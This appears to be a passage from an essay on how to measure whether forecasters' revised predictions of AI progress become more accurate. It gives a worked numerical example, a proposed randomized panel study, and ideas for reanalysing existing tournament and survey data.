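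Suppose a forecaster predicts in January that a benchmark score will rise steadily from 20% to 60% over the year. In July the score is 50%. If she kept her original pace from there, she would predict 70% for December. She instead predicts 78%, and the result is 80%. Her error has fallen from 20 points to 2. Ten of those 18 points came from looking at the current score. The other eight came from deciding that progress was faster than she had thought, and only those eight show that she revised her view of AI progress well.

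A proper study could recruit 200 people in January and ask them for full probability distributions for about twenty December values, such as benchmark scores, revenues and the share of firms using AI. In July everyone would see the current values, and a random half would also see how their own January forecasts were doing. Everyone would then forecast the same December values again. If the half who saw how their forecasts were doing were more accurate, it would be because they had learned about their own errors. A separate group, forecasting for the first time in July, would show whether having an old forecast makes people more or less accurate.

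The researchers could then recalculate each forecast as if the revision had been 30% larger or smaller, as Atanasov and colleagues did for geopolitics. If larger revisions would usually have been more accurate, the forecasters underreacted. The researchers should also compare all the forecasters with a method that only extends the trend, since individual forecasters failed to beat such a method in the 2022 tournament. They would need several years of results, because in a year when AI progress sped up, forecasters who always expect fast progress would seem to have revised well.

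LEAP would be well suited to testing whether revised forecasts are more accurate, because it is already a three-year panel. Its questions would have to concern facts that anyone can check. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after publication because of an error about a question that relied on predicting other people's judgements, which titotal analysed in detail.

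The institute could also try a smaller version now. It has initial and final forecasts from the 2022 tournament, and 38 of the questions have resolved. Scoring both sets for each person would show whether four months of news and argument made them more accurate, though it couldn't separate the two effects. Many people who took the AI Digest survey for 2026, which closed in January, probably also took the previous one. Matching their answers would show whether those who were furthest below the 2025 revenue figure raised their growth forecasts the most. Whether those revisions improved their accuracy can't be judged until the year ends.
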